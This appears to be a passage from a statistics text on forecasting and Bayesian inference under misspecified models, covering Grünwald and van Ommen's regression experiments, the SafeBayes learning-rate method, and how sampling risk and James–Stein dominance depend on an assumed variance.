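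A bad forecast can have a low excess risk, because the benchmark, the best distribution in the model, may be very poor. With a true variance of 100, that distribution has a KL risk of about 47. A forecast whose risk is within 0.02 of that is still of little use to someone who needs accurate probabilities.

A forecast can have this advantage without a prior. Mourtada and Gaïffas propose a non-Bayesian forecast that refits the model once for each possible next outcome, takes the density each refitted model gives that outcome, and rescales these densities to integrate to 1. In the normal example, its variance is (1 + 1/n)² and its excess risk is at most log(1 + 1/n), twice the smallest worst-case excess risk that any forecast can achieve. Like the Bayesian forecast, it is robust because it can issue distributions outside the model.

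### When a wrong model makes Bayesian regression overfit

A good log score does not guarantee good point forecasts. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows this with regressions on up to 50 or 100 independent standard normal predictors. Only the first four predictors matter, each with a coefficient of 0.1.

In the correct-model experiment, the noise variance is always 1/40. In the wrong-model experiment, each observation has a 50% chance of having every predictor and the outcome equal to zero, which puts it exactly on the true regression line. Otherwise, its noise variance is 1/20, so the average is still 1/40. The model assumes the same noise variance for every observation, but it still contains the true regression coefficients.

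In Grünwald and van Ommen's simulations, averaged over 30 runs, standard Bayesian model averaging did very well when the model was correct, and adding more useless predictors did not hurt it. When the model was wrong, it favoured models with too many predictors, had much higher squared-error risk and greatly understated its errors. It recovered in very large samples, but more slowly with 100 predictors than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as strong evidence, though not proof, that it would never recover with infinitely many predictors.

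The posterior does badly here because it gives weight to many complex regressions, whose average does very well on the log score but predicts the outcome poorly. These regressions can all pass close to zero at the easy observations and disagree elsewhere, so averaging them gives a narrow forecast at the easy observations and a wide one at the noisy ones. That forecast fits the data better than any single regression with constant noise, so the posterior keeps them. Someone who cares only about the log score has no reason to change the method.

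A sandwich covariance would not solve this problem. It changes the spread of the posterior but centres it at the maximum likelihood estimate, which overfits even more than standard Bayes. These experiments do not show a general advantage for non-Bayesian methods, because non-Bayesian model selection methods, including AIC and cross-validation, also had serious problems.

The proposed repair gives the likelihood an exponent η, called the learning rate. A value of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a value of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. The SafeBayes algorithm chooses η from the data:

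1. Take a grid of values from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each η, predict every observation from the ones before it.
3. Score each parameter value separately on the new observation, and average these scores over the posterior.
4. Choose the η with the lowest total score.

The third step is important because the averaged forecast already has a good log score, so scoring it instead tends to select an η close to 1. The average of the separate scores is never lower than the score of the averaged forecast, and it is much higher when the regressions in the posterior disagree. SafeBayes therefore penalises the disagreement that causes the overfitting.

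In the wrong-model experiments, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as in the correct-model experiments to reach the same squared-error risk. This is roughly the best one could expect, since half the observations contained almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was only slightly worse than standard Bayes. The experiments show that the failure is possible, but Grünwald and van Ommen call their design "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to learn whether real data cause similar failures.

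### Sampling risk under the wrong model

A statistician who calculates sampling risk from a wrong model also gets a wrong answer. If the assumed variance is 1, the calculated sampling risk of the average of 25 readings is 1/25, or 0.04, the same incorrect value as the posterior risk. Simulating from the assumed model would also give about 0.04. Both risks depend on the assumed variance, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

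Dominance results depend on the model in the same way. Suppose the workshop weighs ten pieces once each and uses the James–Stein estimator, assuming an error variance of 1. If the true variance is σ², the estimator lowers the sampling risk by

(p − 2)²(2σ² − 1)E(1/‖X‖²),

where p = 10. This is negative at every θ if σ² is below 1/2. With a true variance of 0.4 and all pieces exactly nominal, the James–Stein estimator has a risk of 8, compared with 4 for the readings. The theorem is still correct, but it does not apply to this balance.

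Only the risk under the true process, or an estimate of it from real data, avoids this problem. The workshop could weigh one piece 500 times, divide the readings into 20 batches of 25 and calculate the variance of the batch averages. The result would typically be within about 0.05 of 0.16, which is usually enough to show that 0.04 is too low. Forecasts of held-out readings would also reveal the mistake, since their squared errors would average 4.16 instead of the 1.04 the model predicts.

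Neither check would detect a balance that always reads 0.5 milligrams too high, because the same bias affects the held-out readings. To measure the risk of estimating the true mass, the workshop needs reference pieces whose masses it knows from another source.
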